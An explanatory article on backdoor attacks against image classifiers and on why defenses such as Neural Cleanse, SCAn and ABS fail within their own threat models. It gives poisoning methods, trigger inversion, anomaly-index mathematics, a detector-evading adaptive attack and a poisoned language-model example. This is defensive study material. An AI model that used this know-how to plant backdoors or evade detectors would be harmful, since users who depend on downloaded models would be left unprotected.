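# Testing backdoor defenses for failures that need no adaptive attacker

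## Backdoors, defenses and what a threat model promises

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. In *BadNets*, one of the first demonstrations, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of U.S. street signs that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a Post-it-sized sticker on them. The danger arises wherever people rely on models or training data they did not make themselves. For example, a company may hire an outside firm to train its network, download a trained one from a public repository, or gather training images from sources it does not control.

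Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are methods of detecting, blocking or removing backdoors. The survey *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) collects 183 papers that propose one. Such a paper normally includes a threat model that states the attacks and conditions under which the defense should work. Some defenses fail even when those conditions hold and the attacker has never heard of the defense. A defense can fail just because the classifier has two classes instead of ten, has more layers, or was trained for longer.

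### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. A traffic-sign classifier that Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built in 2019 to test their defense of that name will serve as the example. It sorts small color images, 32 pixels by 32, into 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and it learns from 35,288 labeled examples. The attacker picks a trigger, here a white square of four pixels by four in the bottom right corner, and a target label, say "speed limit 80". She stamps the square on some of the training images and changes their labels to the target. For an image $x$, the stamped version is

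$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ holds the colors of the trigger and the mask $m$ equals 1 on the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 everywhere else. Training then runs as usual. The network learns traffic signs from the untouched images, and from the altered ones it learns that a white square in the corner means "speed limit 80".

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how separately the model learns the two things, in an experiment on the same dataset. The researchers stamped a box-shaped trigger on only 200 images, all from a single class, or 0.5% of the training data. The model then assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that class to the target label. It did the same with 54.6% of triggered images across all classes, although it had never seen the trigger on most of those classes. When the trigger was put on random pictures that belonged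 to no class, the model assigned 98.7% of them to the target label. It had learned to treat the trigger as evidence for that label, largely independent of the sign underneath. When the altered images came from ten classes and made up 4.9% of the data, the figure across all classes rose to 95.8%. A backdoor whose trigger works on inputs of every class is called source-agnostic, and most defenses aim at this kind.

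Three numbers describe such an attack, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the standard formulas:

$$\rho = \frac{M}{N},\qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}\big],\qquad \text{CA} = \Pr\big[f(x) = y\big]$$

The poisoning rate $\rho$ is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, $M$ out of $N$. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs stamped with the trigger, an operation written $T$, on which the model $f$ does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary test inputs $x$ to which the model assigns the correct label $y$. Wang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 20% of the training data, depending on the task, and reached an ASR of 97.40% on traffic signs, but attackers often need far less poisoned data. According to Abad and colleagues,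 researchers most often test defenses at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, while a minority go down to 0.5% or up to 20%.

Wang and colleagues' backdoored traffic-sign model had a clean accuracy of 96.51%, against 96.83% for a model they trained the same way on clean data. On the dataset's roughly 12,600 test images, that is about 40 more mistakes. A user who has received only the backdoored model has no clean model to compare it with, and such a small gap would hardly make her suspicious if she did. In the check that Gu and colleagues describe, the user measures the model's accuracy on images she has held back and accepts it if the accuracy reaches some target. None of her images contains the trigger, so she measures only clean accuracy.

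Accuracy on clean images can even favor the backdoored model. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored U.S. network and one without a backdoor on Swedish signs. On clean Swedish images, the backdoored network scored 74.9% and the other 72.7%. With the trigger present, the backdoored network dropped to 61.6%. The user can't simply try out triggers either. Even if she knew that the trigger was a four-by-four block of pure black and white pixels, she would face about 55 million combinations of pattern and position.

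### What defenses inspect and what they do

The user cannot see the backdoor in the accuracy figures, so a defense has to use other evidence. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods for detecting Trojans (another word for backdoors) by what they examine.

Some defenses examine the training data. Activation Clustering splits the training images into two groups by the network's internal responses, in the hope that the poisoned images will gather in one group. This requires the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has, and it cannot catch an attacker who edits the model's weights directly. Other defenses examine inputs while the model is in use. STRIP blends each incoming image with clean ones. An ordinary sign becomes hard to recognize in the mixture, but the network still confidently classifies a sign with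 the white square as "speed limit 80".

The remaining group of defenses examines the finished model, and most of the cases that follow involve this group. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion. For each of the 43 labels, it searches for the smallest pattern that would push all images into that label, and it raises an alarm if one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest. ABS (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) changes the activity of single neurons to see whether one alone can force a particular label. MNTD, by Xu and colleagues, uses a meta-classifier, a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart.

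Defenses also differ in what they do with their findings. A detector gives a verdict on a dataset, an input or a model. A removal method changes the model, for example by deleting suspicious neurons or by further training, and researchers judge it by how far the ASR falls and how much clean accuracy survives. Wang and colleagues do both, using the pattern they recover to repair the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (September 2026) notes that neither its own results nor the studies it reviews justify inferring robust removal from a low measured ASR. A user can measure clean accuracy after a repair, but she can't check a detector's "clean" verdict against the truth, so she has to rely on the claim made for the detector.

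### The threat model as a general claim

The fullest account of what that claim should contain comes from the neighboring field of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool a model without tampering with the model itself. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that a threat model specifies the conditions under which a defense should be secure and the guarantee it gives under those conditions. The threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They also insist that it be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment must be able to contradict it.

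For backdoors, the defender's resources matter as much as the attacker's, because a defender without the training set can't use a method that needs it. The claim then has this form: for every attack of type $A$, a defender with resources $R$ can use the defense successfully. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but only if the attack really is of type $A$. Carlini and colleagues apply this condition strictly. If researchers claim that a defense protects against changes up to a certain size by one measure, an attack that is small by a different measure may teach something useful, but it does not break the defense.

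The four defenses below show how much the stated parts of the claim vary. The last is Tang and colleagues' SCAn.

| Defense | What it examines | Attacks that its authors cover | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) | The finished model | A reasonably small trigger that sends arbitrary inputs to a target label; most labels uninfected | The model, correctly labeled samples, computing power |
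| ABS (Liu and colleagues) | Neurons of the finished model | One trigger per target label, effective on inputs of any class | The model, at least one clean input per class |
| MNTD (Xu and colleagues) | The finished model's answers to queries | Triggers of any shape, place and size; any way of planting them in software | Query access with output probabilities, a small clean dataset |
| SCAn (Tang and colleagues) | The model's internal responses to its data | Poisoned training data, even from an attacker who knows the defense | The data, the model, a clean set of 1% to 10% of the training set's size |

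Conditions on trigger size, type of backdoor and access to clean data recur throughout the threat models, and they matter. Tang and colleagues showed that the type of backdoor matters by adding "cover" images to the poisoned data. These are images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. With 2.1% of the training data altered, the trigger caused 97% of images from the chosen class to be classified as the target class, but only 12.1% of images from the other classes. Liu and colleagues exclude backdoors tied to one class from the goals of ABS, so failing to detect one would not contradict their claims.

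Newer papers still disagree about what a defender can normally see. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) treats full access to the model's weights and internal signals as standard, on the grounds that owners and auditors inspect models before deployment. *STEP* (2026), a defense for audio models, assumes an outside auditor who can submit inputs but sees only the predicted label. Even with this limited access, the paper requires the defense to work however the attacker introduced the backdoor.

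Papers usually leave other conditions unstated. In describing their attack model and the defender's resources, Wang and colleagues set no minimum number of classes, maximum network depth, poisoning rate or training length. Liu and colleagues give the attacker full control of training without saying how much data the attacker poisons. Xu and colleagues allow the attacker any strategy but set no condition on how long the inspected model has trained. Tang and colleagues come closest to restricting the task. They design SCAn for problems such as recognizing faces and traffic signs, where factors such as lighting and pose vary in the same way within every class.

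Researchers who leave a condition unstated could fairly deny claiming that their results hold for every value of it. Liu and colleagues write that their assumptions hold for the datasets, model structures and attacks they studied and may fail in new settings. Wang and colleagues assume that most labels are uninfected, which, taken literally, already rules out a two-class model with one infected label, since one out of two is not a majority. They do not draw that conclusion, but Xu and colleagues, comparing rival methods in an appendix, pointed out that Neural Cleanse needs at least three classes.

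The narrow reading, which limits a defense's claim to the settings tested, protects authors more than anyone else. Abad and colleagues found that most papers test a defense on about three datasets and one to three types of model. Under the narrow reading, a user with a different network cannot rely on the claim, and she cannot learn this from the defense's output.

### Adaptive attacks and non-adaptive failures

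In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (April 2022), Qiu, Ma and colleagues studied these unstated conditions. They asked whether an influential defense works across different scenarios within its own threat model and, if not, which factors weaken it and by how much. There had already been scattered warnings, including the remark by Xu and colleagues, but Qiu and colleagues tried to find such cases systematically, using the original authors' code.

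They distinguish their cases from adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs to defeat a specific defense she knows about. They cite a 2020 example by Tan and Shokri. Many detectors rely on triggered and ordinary images producing different patterns of activity inside the network. Tan and Shokri therefore trained the network to make the two patterns as hard to tell apart as possible, while it also learned its normal task and the backdoor. To do the same with the traffic-sign classifier, an attacker would have to control the training process and know what kind of detector she needs to evade.

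A non-adaptive failure is a failure inside the claimed threat model that comes from ordinary variation in the task, data, model or settings, without any attempt by the attacker to evade the defense. Suppose the attacker keeps the same white square and the same crude poisoning method, but the customer wants a classifier with two classes, "stop sign" and "any other sign". Qiu and colleagues proved that Neural Cleanse will then pass the model as clean whether or not it contains a backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to know that Neural Cleanse exists.

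To keep their cases inside the claims, Qiu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and ABS only on source-agnostic backdoors with a fixed patch covering 3.5% of the image, and on datasets common in the original papers. The journal version of October 2023, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), extends the study to SCAn and names five factors that can make a defense fail:

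- Binary classification: the model has only two classes, which leaves little to compare when a defense looks for the odd one out.
- Poisoning rate: the attacker alters more or less of the training data, which can change how the backdoor sits in the network even when the ASR stays near 100%.
- Model complexity: the network has more layers or more parameters than those on which the authors developed the defense.
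- Judging a single model: the user has one model and needs a yes or no, while the authors have shown only that their scores separate large groups of models.
- Hyperparameter sensitivity: the result depends on settings such as the number of passes through the training data or the number of examples the network processes at a time.

None of these is unusual. A buyer may not know the poisoning rate or the training schedule, so she cannot tell whether the defense works in her case. If it does not, a "clean" verdict gives her false assurance that the model is safe.

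### Ranking many models and judging one

Unlike the other factors, judging a single model concerns how researchers report success. Many detectors give each model a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Researchers often summarize these scores with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. A detector declares a single model backdoored when the model's score is above the detection threshold.

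A detector might give four clean traffic-sign models scores of 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four backdoored ones scores of 5, 7, 8 and 9. The backdoored model has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, all except the pair of 5 and 6, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 94%. With the threshold at 4.5, the detector catches every backdoor and raises one false alarm. At 6.5, it raises no false alarms and misses one backdoor.

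Now suppose that every score drops by ten points for some reason unrelated to backdoors. The order of the models doesn't change, so the AUC is still 94%. But all eight scores are now below 4.5, so a detector with that threshold passes every model, including the four with backdoors. If the scores rise by ten points instead, the detector flags all eight. Either way, its accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

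Wang and colleagues fix the threshold for Neural Cleanse in advance. The method classifies a model as backdoored when the anomaly index, a measure of how far one label's pattern stands out from the rest, exceeds 2. Xu and colleagues report an average AUC of 97% for MNTD, but Qiu and colleagues object that it is unclear how a user should derive a threshold from that result. Someone who has downloaded one traffic-sign model has one score and no others to compare it with, so a high AUC helps her only if she also has a threshold that suits her model.

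## Neural Cleanse and SCAn: outlier tests with few classes and deep networks

Neural Cleanse can test a single model because it compares the model's labels with one another. The comparison works when there are enough labels and the uninfected ones resemble each other. It cannot work with two labels, and with three the result depends heavily on chance. SCAn inspects training data rather than finished models, but it ends with the same comparison.

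### How Neural Cleanse reaches a verdict

Wang and colleagues reason that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a clean traffic-sign network classify every kind of sign as "speed limit 80" takes a large change to the image. In the backdoored network, adding the white square is enough, so the smallest change that works on all images is no larger than the square. The other 42 labels have no such shortcut.

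The first step is to take one label, $y_t$, and search for the mask $m$ and the colors $\Delta$ that minimize

$$\ell\big(y_t,\ f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

over a set of clean images $x$. The term $\ell$ is the classification error, which is small when the network assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, the norm is just the number of pixels that the pattern covers. During the search the entries may take any value in between, which lets the optimizer change them gradually. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a small pattern matters compared with an effective one, and Wang and colleagues adjust it as the search runs so that the pattern keeps working on more than 99% of the images.

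The second step repeats this search for every label. On the backdoored traffic-sign network, the search for the target label found a pattern in the right corner with a norm of 14.71, compared with 16 for the attacker's four-by-four-pixel square.

The last step looks for an outlier among the norms. Call them $t_1, \dots, t_N$, one per label. The anomaly index is

$$\text{AI} = \frac{|\min(t) - \text{med}(t)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD} = \text{med}\big(|t_i - \text{med}(t)|\big)$$

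where med stands for the median. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, measures how widely the norms spread: half of them lie closer to the median than this distance and half lie farther away. One extreme value hardly affects it, whereas the same value would inflate a standard deviation and so partly hide itself. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, Wang and colleagues write, a value with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. They flag only labels with unusually small norms, since a large norm means that a label is hard to reach.

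Neural Cleanse evaluated its outlier test on six backdoored models and the matching clean ones. The tasks had between 10 and 2,622 labels, and the largest networks had 16 layers. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean one an index below 2, so the threshold separated the two groups.

### Two, three and ten classes

Suppose now that the model has two labels, with norms $t_1 < t_2$. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, $(t_1+t_2)/2$, and both norms lie at the same distance from it, $d = (t_2-t_1)/2$. The MAD is the median of $d$ and $d$, which is $d$. The index is therefore

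$$\text{AI} = \frac{d}{1.4826\cdot d} = \frac{1}{1.4826} \approx 0.67$$

whatever the norms are. A model with norms of 15 and 400, where one label is suspiciously easy to reach, gets the same index as a model with norms of 200 and 210. (If the two norms are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero.) This is how Qiu and colleagues proved that every two-class model passes. Lowering the threshold would not help. Below 0.67, the method would flag every two-class model instead, because the index no longer contains any information about the model.

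Two-class models are common. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, give sentiment classification and disease diagnosis as examples. They add that methods of this kind also lose accuracy when there are more than two classes but still only a few, because too few values remain to estimate what is normal.

Three classes show how this happens. With norms $t_1 < t_2 < t_3$, the median is $t_2$, and the three distances from it are $t_2-t_1$, zero and $t_3-t_2$. Their median is the smaller of the two gaps. If the lower gap is the smaller one, it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the index is 0.67 again. If the upper gap is smaller, the index is

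$$\text{AI} = \frac{t_2-t_1}{1.4826\,(t_3-t_2)}$$

which exceeds 2 only if $t_2-t_1$ is more than about 2.97 times $t_3-t_2$. Take a backdoored model with norms of 15, 80 and 100. The gaps are 65 and 20, the index is 2.2, and Neural Cleanse flags the model. If the third norm is 110 instead, the index falls to 1.5 and the model passes. The backdoor and its trigger are the same in both cases. All that has changed is how hard it is to reach one of the uninfected labels.

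Clean models can also exceed the threshold of 2. A clean three-class model with norms of 60, 80 and 85 has an index of 2.7 because two of its labels happen to be about equally hard to reach. The threshold assumes that a clean model's norms are independent draws from one normal distribution. Under that assumption, the smallest of three norms has an index above 2 about 23% of the time.

More labels make the estimate of the spread more stable, but the test's result still depends on the uninfected labels. The two hypothetical ten-class models below have the same smallest trigger.

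| Norms of the ten labels | Median | MAD | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85, 90 | 73.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | Backdoored |
| 20, 30, 45, 60, 70, 80, 95, 110, 130, 150 | 75 | 32.5 | 1.1 | Clean |

In both models, the suspicious label's norm is about 54 below the median. It stands out in the first model because the other nine norms are close together, but looks ordinary in the second, where they are far apart.

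Even a single-pixel trigger would not change the verdict on the second model. A norm cannot fall below zero, so the largest index a label can reach on the low side is the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. For the second model, that is 75 divided by 48.2, or about 1.6. Once the MAD exceeds about a third of the median, Neural Cleanse can no longer flag anything. This can happen on any task where some classes are much easier to imitate than others.

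Wang and colleagues also noticed that the number of labels affects how large a trigger they can detect. They enlarged the trigger until the norm of the target label could no longer be distinguished from the others. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on a face-recognition task with 1,283 labels, but only up to 18% on handwritten digits, which have ten labels. They explain that uninfected labels need larger patterns when there are more labels, so a larger trigger can still be detected.

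When a model has a very large number of labels, Neural Cleanse can flag many uninfected ones. In the backdoored face-recognition model, it flagged the right label and 23 uninfected ones. Chance alone would produce roughly that many, since 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which is about 29 of 1,283 labels. The normal distribution is only a rough guide, because the clean version of the same model stayed below the threshold. Tang and colleagues also found many false flags on traffic signs. Across 1,376 models with backdoors tied to one class, a kind Neural Cleanse does not aim to find, it flagged 3,096 uninfected labels, more than two per model.

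Wang and colleagues do not regard the extra labels as a problem, because they argue that these labels really are more vulnerable than the rest. They also found that repairing them lowers clean accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for someone who knows the model is backdoored and wants to repair it. It doesn't help a user deciding whether to accept the model, because one falsely flagged label is enough to make a clean model fail the test.

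### Four deep networks

The formula gives the effect of the number of classes directly, but Qiu and colleagues had to run an experiment to measure the effect of the network. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of four image-recognition networks and two datasets, CIFAR10 (ten classes of everyday objects and animals) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The trigger was a small white square on CIFAR10 and a small white triangle on GTSRB. All eight backdoors worked, with an ASR between 99.35% and 99.88%, and none lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points.

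| Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 | Both models judged correctly | Both flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 | Both passed as clean | Both flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 | Both passed as clean | Both passed as clean |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 | Both passed as clean | Both passed as clean |

Neural Cleanse correctly distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one in only one of eight pairs. It flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones. Qiu and colleagues observed that the difference in index between the clean and backdoored models tended to shrink as the networks got deeper.

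They found that on the deeper networks, the pattern recovered for the target label looked less like the trigger and more like the objects in the target class. They suggest this is because complex networks extract more abstract features, which makes the search for the trigger harder.

This could make the verdict wrong in two ways. First, the search may return a pattern larger than the trigger, which covers about 36 of an image's 1,024 pixels. A pattern of the trigger's size exists for the target label in every backdoored network, so a longer or better-tuned search might find it. Second, the search may succeed, but the uninfected labels may be almost as easy to reach as the target label, or may differ widely among themselves, as in the second ten-class example. In that case a better search would not help. The published indices and pictures do not show which of the two happened.

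Depth also doesn't fully explain the results. Qiu and colleagues included VGG19 as the shallow network, but Neural Cleanse failed on it too when the task was classifying traffic signs. Wang and colleagues had succeeded on the same dataset with an eight-layer network, and on face recognition with 16-layer networks. The number of parameters explains even less, since ResNeXt152 has the fewest of the four networks. ResNet101 got opposite verdicts on the two datasets, so the task matters at least as much as the architecture.

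The experiment has only one clean and one backdoored model per combination, so it can't be used to estimate how much the index would vary if the same network were trained again from a different random start. Retraining could easily move a model near the threshold to the other side. Qiu and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse always classifies backdoored models with deeper networks as benign, but in their own results it flagged the backdoored ResNet101 on traffic signs, along with its clean counterpart. The experiment does support the claim that a verdict on a deep network can be wrong in either direction, even with a trigger that should be easy to find.

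*NTD* (2021), which proposes a rival defense, offers some support. It describes Neural Cleanse as sometimes unstable within its own threat model, rejecting clean models or accepting backdoored ones. Abad and colleagues re-ran Neural Cleanse in 2025, and TrojAI, a U.S. government program, tested trigger inversion and other detectors on models the detectors' developers had not seen.

Wang and colleagues come closest to a reply in a notice on their code's web page, where they write that they have seen several cases in which incorrect configuration led to poor detection, and offer to help users find the correct settings. Incorrect configuration may well explain some of the failures, although Qiu and colleagues worked from the same code. But a researcher who planted the backdoor can see that detection has failed and look for better settings, while a user who gets a "clean" verdict on a downloaded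 model has no reason to suspect the configuration.

Despite this, Qiu and colleagues rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three model-inspecting defenses they tested, because it works in common cases.

### SCAn: the same index applied to training data

SCAn starts from the training images. It feeds each one through the network and records the representation, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The method assumes that every representation is a sum of two parts:

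$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

All images of class $t$ share the identity $\mu_t$ but differ in the variation $\varepsilon$, such as lighting or viewing angle. Tang and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class, so they can estimate that distribution from a small set of clean images and apply the estimate to all classes.

A poisoned class breaks the pattern. The training images labeled "speed limit 80" now include real speed-limit signs and other signs with a white square, so the class has two identities instead of one. SCAn tries to separate them. It assigns the images of a class to two groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, moves every image to the group that fits it better, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then compares how well the two explanations fit the class's representations $R_t$:

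$$J_t = 2\log\frac{P(R_t \mid \text{two groups})}{P(R_t \mid \text{one group})}$$

A high $J_t$ means that the class looks like a mixture. This step examines each class separately, so it would work as well with two classes as with 43.

The final step does not. To decide which values of $J_t$ are too high, SCAn first rescales them to $\bar J_t$ and then computes

$$J^*_t = \frac{|\bar J_t - \text{med}(\bar J)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}(\bar J)}$$

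SCAn reports a class as contaminated when $J^*_t$ exceeds $e^2$, about 7.39. Apart from the threshold, this is the Neural Cleanse formula with $\bar J$ in place of the norms. The two-class proof does not depend on the values being norms, so it also applies to SCAn. With two classes, $J^*$ is 0.67 for both, so SCAn cannot report either as contaminated.

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on a two-class task, distinguishing dogs from fish. They used an attack called Poison Frogs, in which the attacker slightly alters images so that they still look like their original class but the network represents them more like another class. They added 70 such images to the dog class, reported that $J$ was far higher for dogs than for fish, and concluded that SCAn defeats the attack. The separation into two groups had worked, and the larger $J$ was easy to see. But they gave only the raw $J$, not the index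 $J^*$ that determines SCAn's verdict. Running the published procedure to the end would have given a $J^*$ of 0.67 for both classes.

In theory, $\bar J_t$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution in a clean class, so a threshold could be set without comparing classes. Real clean classes can deviate from this distribution. On a large face dataset, Tang and colleagues noticed that uninfected people with both baby and adult photos had a higher index than other uninfected people, because their photos form two groups. Comparing classes allows for some of this variation, as long as there are enough classes to estimate how much is typical.

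With three classes, SCAn flags the highest value only if its distance from the middle value is more than about 11 times the distance between the lower two. A strong backdoor can meet this condition because $J$ has no upper limit, whereas norms in Neural Cleanse cannot fall below zero. In the tests by Tang and colleagues with the full index, the target class stood above the others by orders of magnitude. The problem with three classes is false alarms. The threshold of 7.39 is meant to keep the chance of error below one in a billion, but if the three values are independent draws from one normal distribution, SCAn flags the highest about 7% of the time, because the lower two sometimes lie close together.

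Tang and colleagues acknowledge that SCAn also needs some clean data and some images with the trigger. It still worked when the clean images amounted to only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images carried the trigger. Without triggered images, there is no second group for SCAn to find. When it checks images one at a time as they arrive, Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable. Under these conditions, SCAn detected 99% of classes with an ordinary source-agnostic backdoor on CIFAR10 and the traffic signs, and raised no false alarms.

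Other researchers have had less success with SCAn. *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* reports that it, too, fails inside its claimed threat model. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022), which studies how to trace a model's outputs to particular training examples, ran SCAn for comparison. On two benchmarks built from CIFAR10, SCAn wrongly selected many clean images. The study attributes this to the small number of poisoned examples and considers it consistent with the figure of 50, so the result hardly counts against the stated claim.

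The other two benchmarks contained hundreds of poisoned examples, and SCAn picked out every one without a false alarm. Yet its index identified the poisoned class on only one dataset, EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. So on at least one benchmark, SCAn separated the poisoned examples perfectly, but its comparison across classes failed to identify the class they were in.

*PiDAn* (2022) also reports weaker separation. In its tests, SCAn found the infected classes about as often as PiDAn did but flagged many more clean classes as infected. SCAn identified only about 60% of the poisoned images and mistook around 40% of the authentic ones for poisoned. These figures deserve some caution because *PiDAn* presents a competing defense and the comparison used representations from its own attacks. Still, the false alarm rates are far above the near-zero rates in the original SCAn paper.

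### What later methods repaired

One repair is almost as old as Neural Cleanse. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes a method that inverts a pattern for each ordered pair of classes, one as the source and one as the target. Ten classes then yield 90 values instead of ten. The method turns the values upside down, so that a small pattern gives a large number, and fits a curve to those that appear to come from uninfected pairs. It then works out how surprising the largest number is. If $G(r)$ is the probability that one value from an uninfected pair stays below $r$, the probability that the largest of $n$ independent values exceeds $r$ is

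$$p = 1 - G(r)^n$$

The method declares the model backdoored when this probability is very small. Because the formula includes the number of classes, $n$, the test becomes stricter as $n$ grows. A fixed cutoff does not adjust for $n$. If the norms of clean labels were normally distributed, the chance that at least one fell two or more standard deviations below the mean would be 21% with ten labels and 63% with 43.

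*UMD* (2023) keeps the median-deviation index but adapts the threshold to the number of values, which depends largely on the number of classes. It also excludes suspected backdoor pairs when estimating the median and spread, so that the backdoor doesn't distort those estimates.

Two classes, however, form only two ordered pairs, too few for any threshold to identify an outlier. Xiang and colleagues therefore test each class separately. For each clean image of a class, their method finds the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, then measures the share of the class's other images that the same change also causes the network to misclassify. The average share is the expected transferability, or ET. Suppose the user has 20 images of stop signs. In a clean model, a change found for one image might work on an average of three of the other 19, for an ET of 0.16. In a backdoored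 model, the smallest change tends to resemble the trigger, which works on nearly all images, so it might work on an average of 17 of the other 19, for an ET of 0.89. The method flags the model if ET exceeds ½ for either class.

The threshold of ½ comes from a short calculation. Take two random images of the same class. Let $P_{MT}$ be the probability that the change for each one also works on the other, and $P_{NT}$ the probability that neither change works on the other image. In all remaining cases exactly one of the two changes carries over, which counts half toward the average. Therefore

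$$\text{ET} = P_{MT} + \tfrac12\,(1 - P_{MT} - P_{NT}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(P_{MT} - P_{NT})$$

and ET is above ½ exactly when mutual transfer is more likely than no transfer at all. With a successful backdoor, mutual transfer should be the rule. Without one, Xiang and colleagues expect that two images will usually need different changes. They prove the bound for a simplified linear classifier and otherwise rely on experiments, including their own on six image datasets. The method needs neither clean reference models nor a minimum number of classes, but a user with an unusual task still has to trust that the second expectation holds there. A clean model in which one small change happened to work on most images of a class would fail the test.

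The most recent fix addresses patterns that resemble the target class, the problem that Qiu and colleagues saw in deep networks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM* that a label can be easy to reach because the model has a backdoor or because the class has strong features of its own. Strong features can cause false alarms in clean models and hide the target label in backdoored ones. A low poisoning rate can also hide the target label if the trigger leaves only a weak signal. Li, Yang and colleagues penalize candidate triggers that push the network's internal response toward the ordinary features of the target class. They report that adding such a penalty to three earlier image detectors substantially improved detection and reduced false alarms.

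In their own two-class example, Li and colleagues trained a small language model to label movie reviews as positive or negative and planted a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." by poisoning 0.5% of the negative examples. The ASR was 100%. They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens (words or pieces of words) by how strongly each moved the model from "negative" to "positive". The top tokens included "Effective" and "adept", which suggest a good review anyway, and "seriously" came 830th. With the penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" dropped to 2,354th. The result depends on two new settings, the layer where the method measures the internal response and the weight of the penalty. Li and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing both.

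## ABS: detection that depends on how much data was poisoned

ABS checks a network's neurons one at a time for one that can set off the backdoor by itself. Because it doesn't compare labels to reach its verdict, it can produce an informative score even for a two-class model. Qiu and colleagues found that the released code stopped detecting backdoors when they poisoned less of the training data, although the attack worked as well as before. A later study found no such effect.

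### From a neuron to a verdict

A neuron's activation is the number it passes to the next layer. Liu and colleagues feed the network a clean image, hold all other neurons in the layer at their normal values, and vary one neuron's activation while recording the output for every label. In their illustration, the neuron's normal activation is 20. Raising it to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, and the network classifies the image as a car.

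ABS repeats this with at least one image per class. Let $z_t(v,x)$ be the output for label $t$ when the neuron is set to $v$ on image $x$, and $z_t(x)$ the normal output. The neuron's effect on label $t$ is

$$E_t = \min_x\Big[\max_v z_t(v,x) - z_t(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ runs over clean images from the other classes. Because of the minimum, $E_t$ is large only if the neuron pushes every image toward $t$, as a source-agnostic trigger would. ABS ranks neurons by the gap between their largest and second-largest effect, since a neuron that raises several labels probably represents a feature they share. It keeps the top ten.

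Setting a neuron by hand doesn't prove that any image could bring it to that value. For each of the ten neurons, ABS therefore inverts a trigger by minimizing

$$w_1 D(x') - w_2\,a(x') + w_3\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x'$ is the stamped image and $m$ is the mask, as in Neural Cleanse. $a$ is the activation of the suspected neuron, $D$ is the change in the other neurons of its layer, and the weights $w$ balance the terms. The search looks for a small pattern that activates one neuron without changing the others in its layer. Liu and colleagues expect this to fail in most clean networks, where the same part of an image activates many neurons.

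ABS then stamps each pattern on clean images that it did not use in the search. The score is the share of these stamped images that the network assigns to the target label. According to Qiu and colleagues, the released code flags a model if its score exceeds 0.88.

Clean models can come close to this threshold. The highest score among Liu and colleagues' clean CIFAR10 models was 0.80, from patterns that looked like antlers and made the model label most images "deer". Scores also depend on the task. When they scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown history, the 15 that classify people by gender, with two labels, averaged 0.71, while the 15 that classify by age, with eight labels, averaged 0.35.

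### The assumption about single neurons

Liu and colleagues state that ABS assumes one neuron is enough to raise the output for the target label, even if other neurons also carry the backdoor. In their own models, they found an average of two to eight compromised neurons, depending on the dataset and network, each of which led to a working trigger. The count could not exceed ten because ABS examines only ten candidates. ABS is likely to miss a backdoor that needs several neurons to act together.

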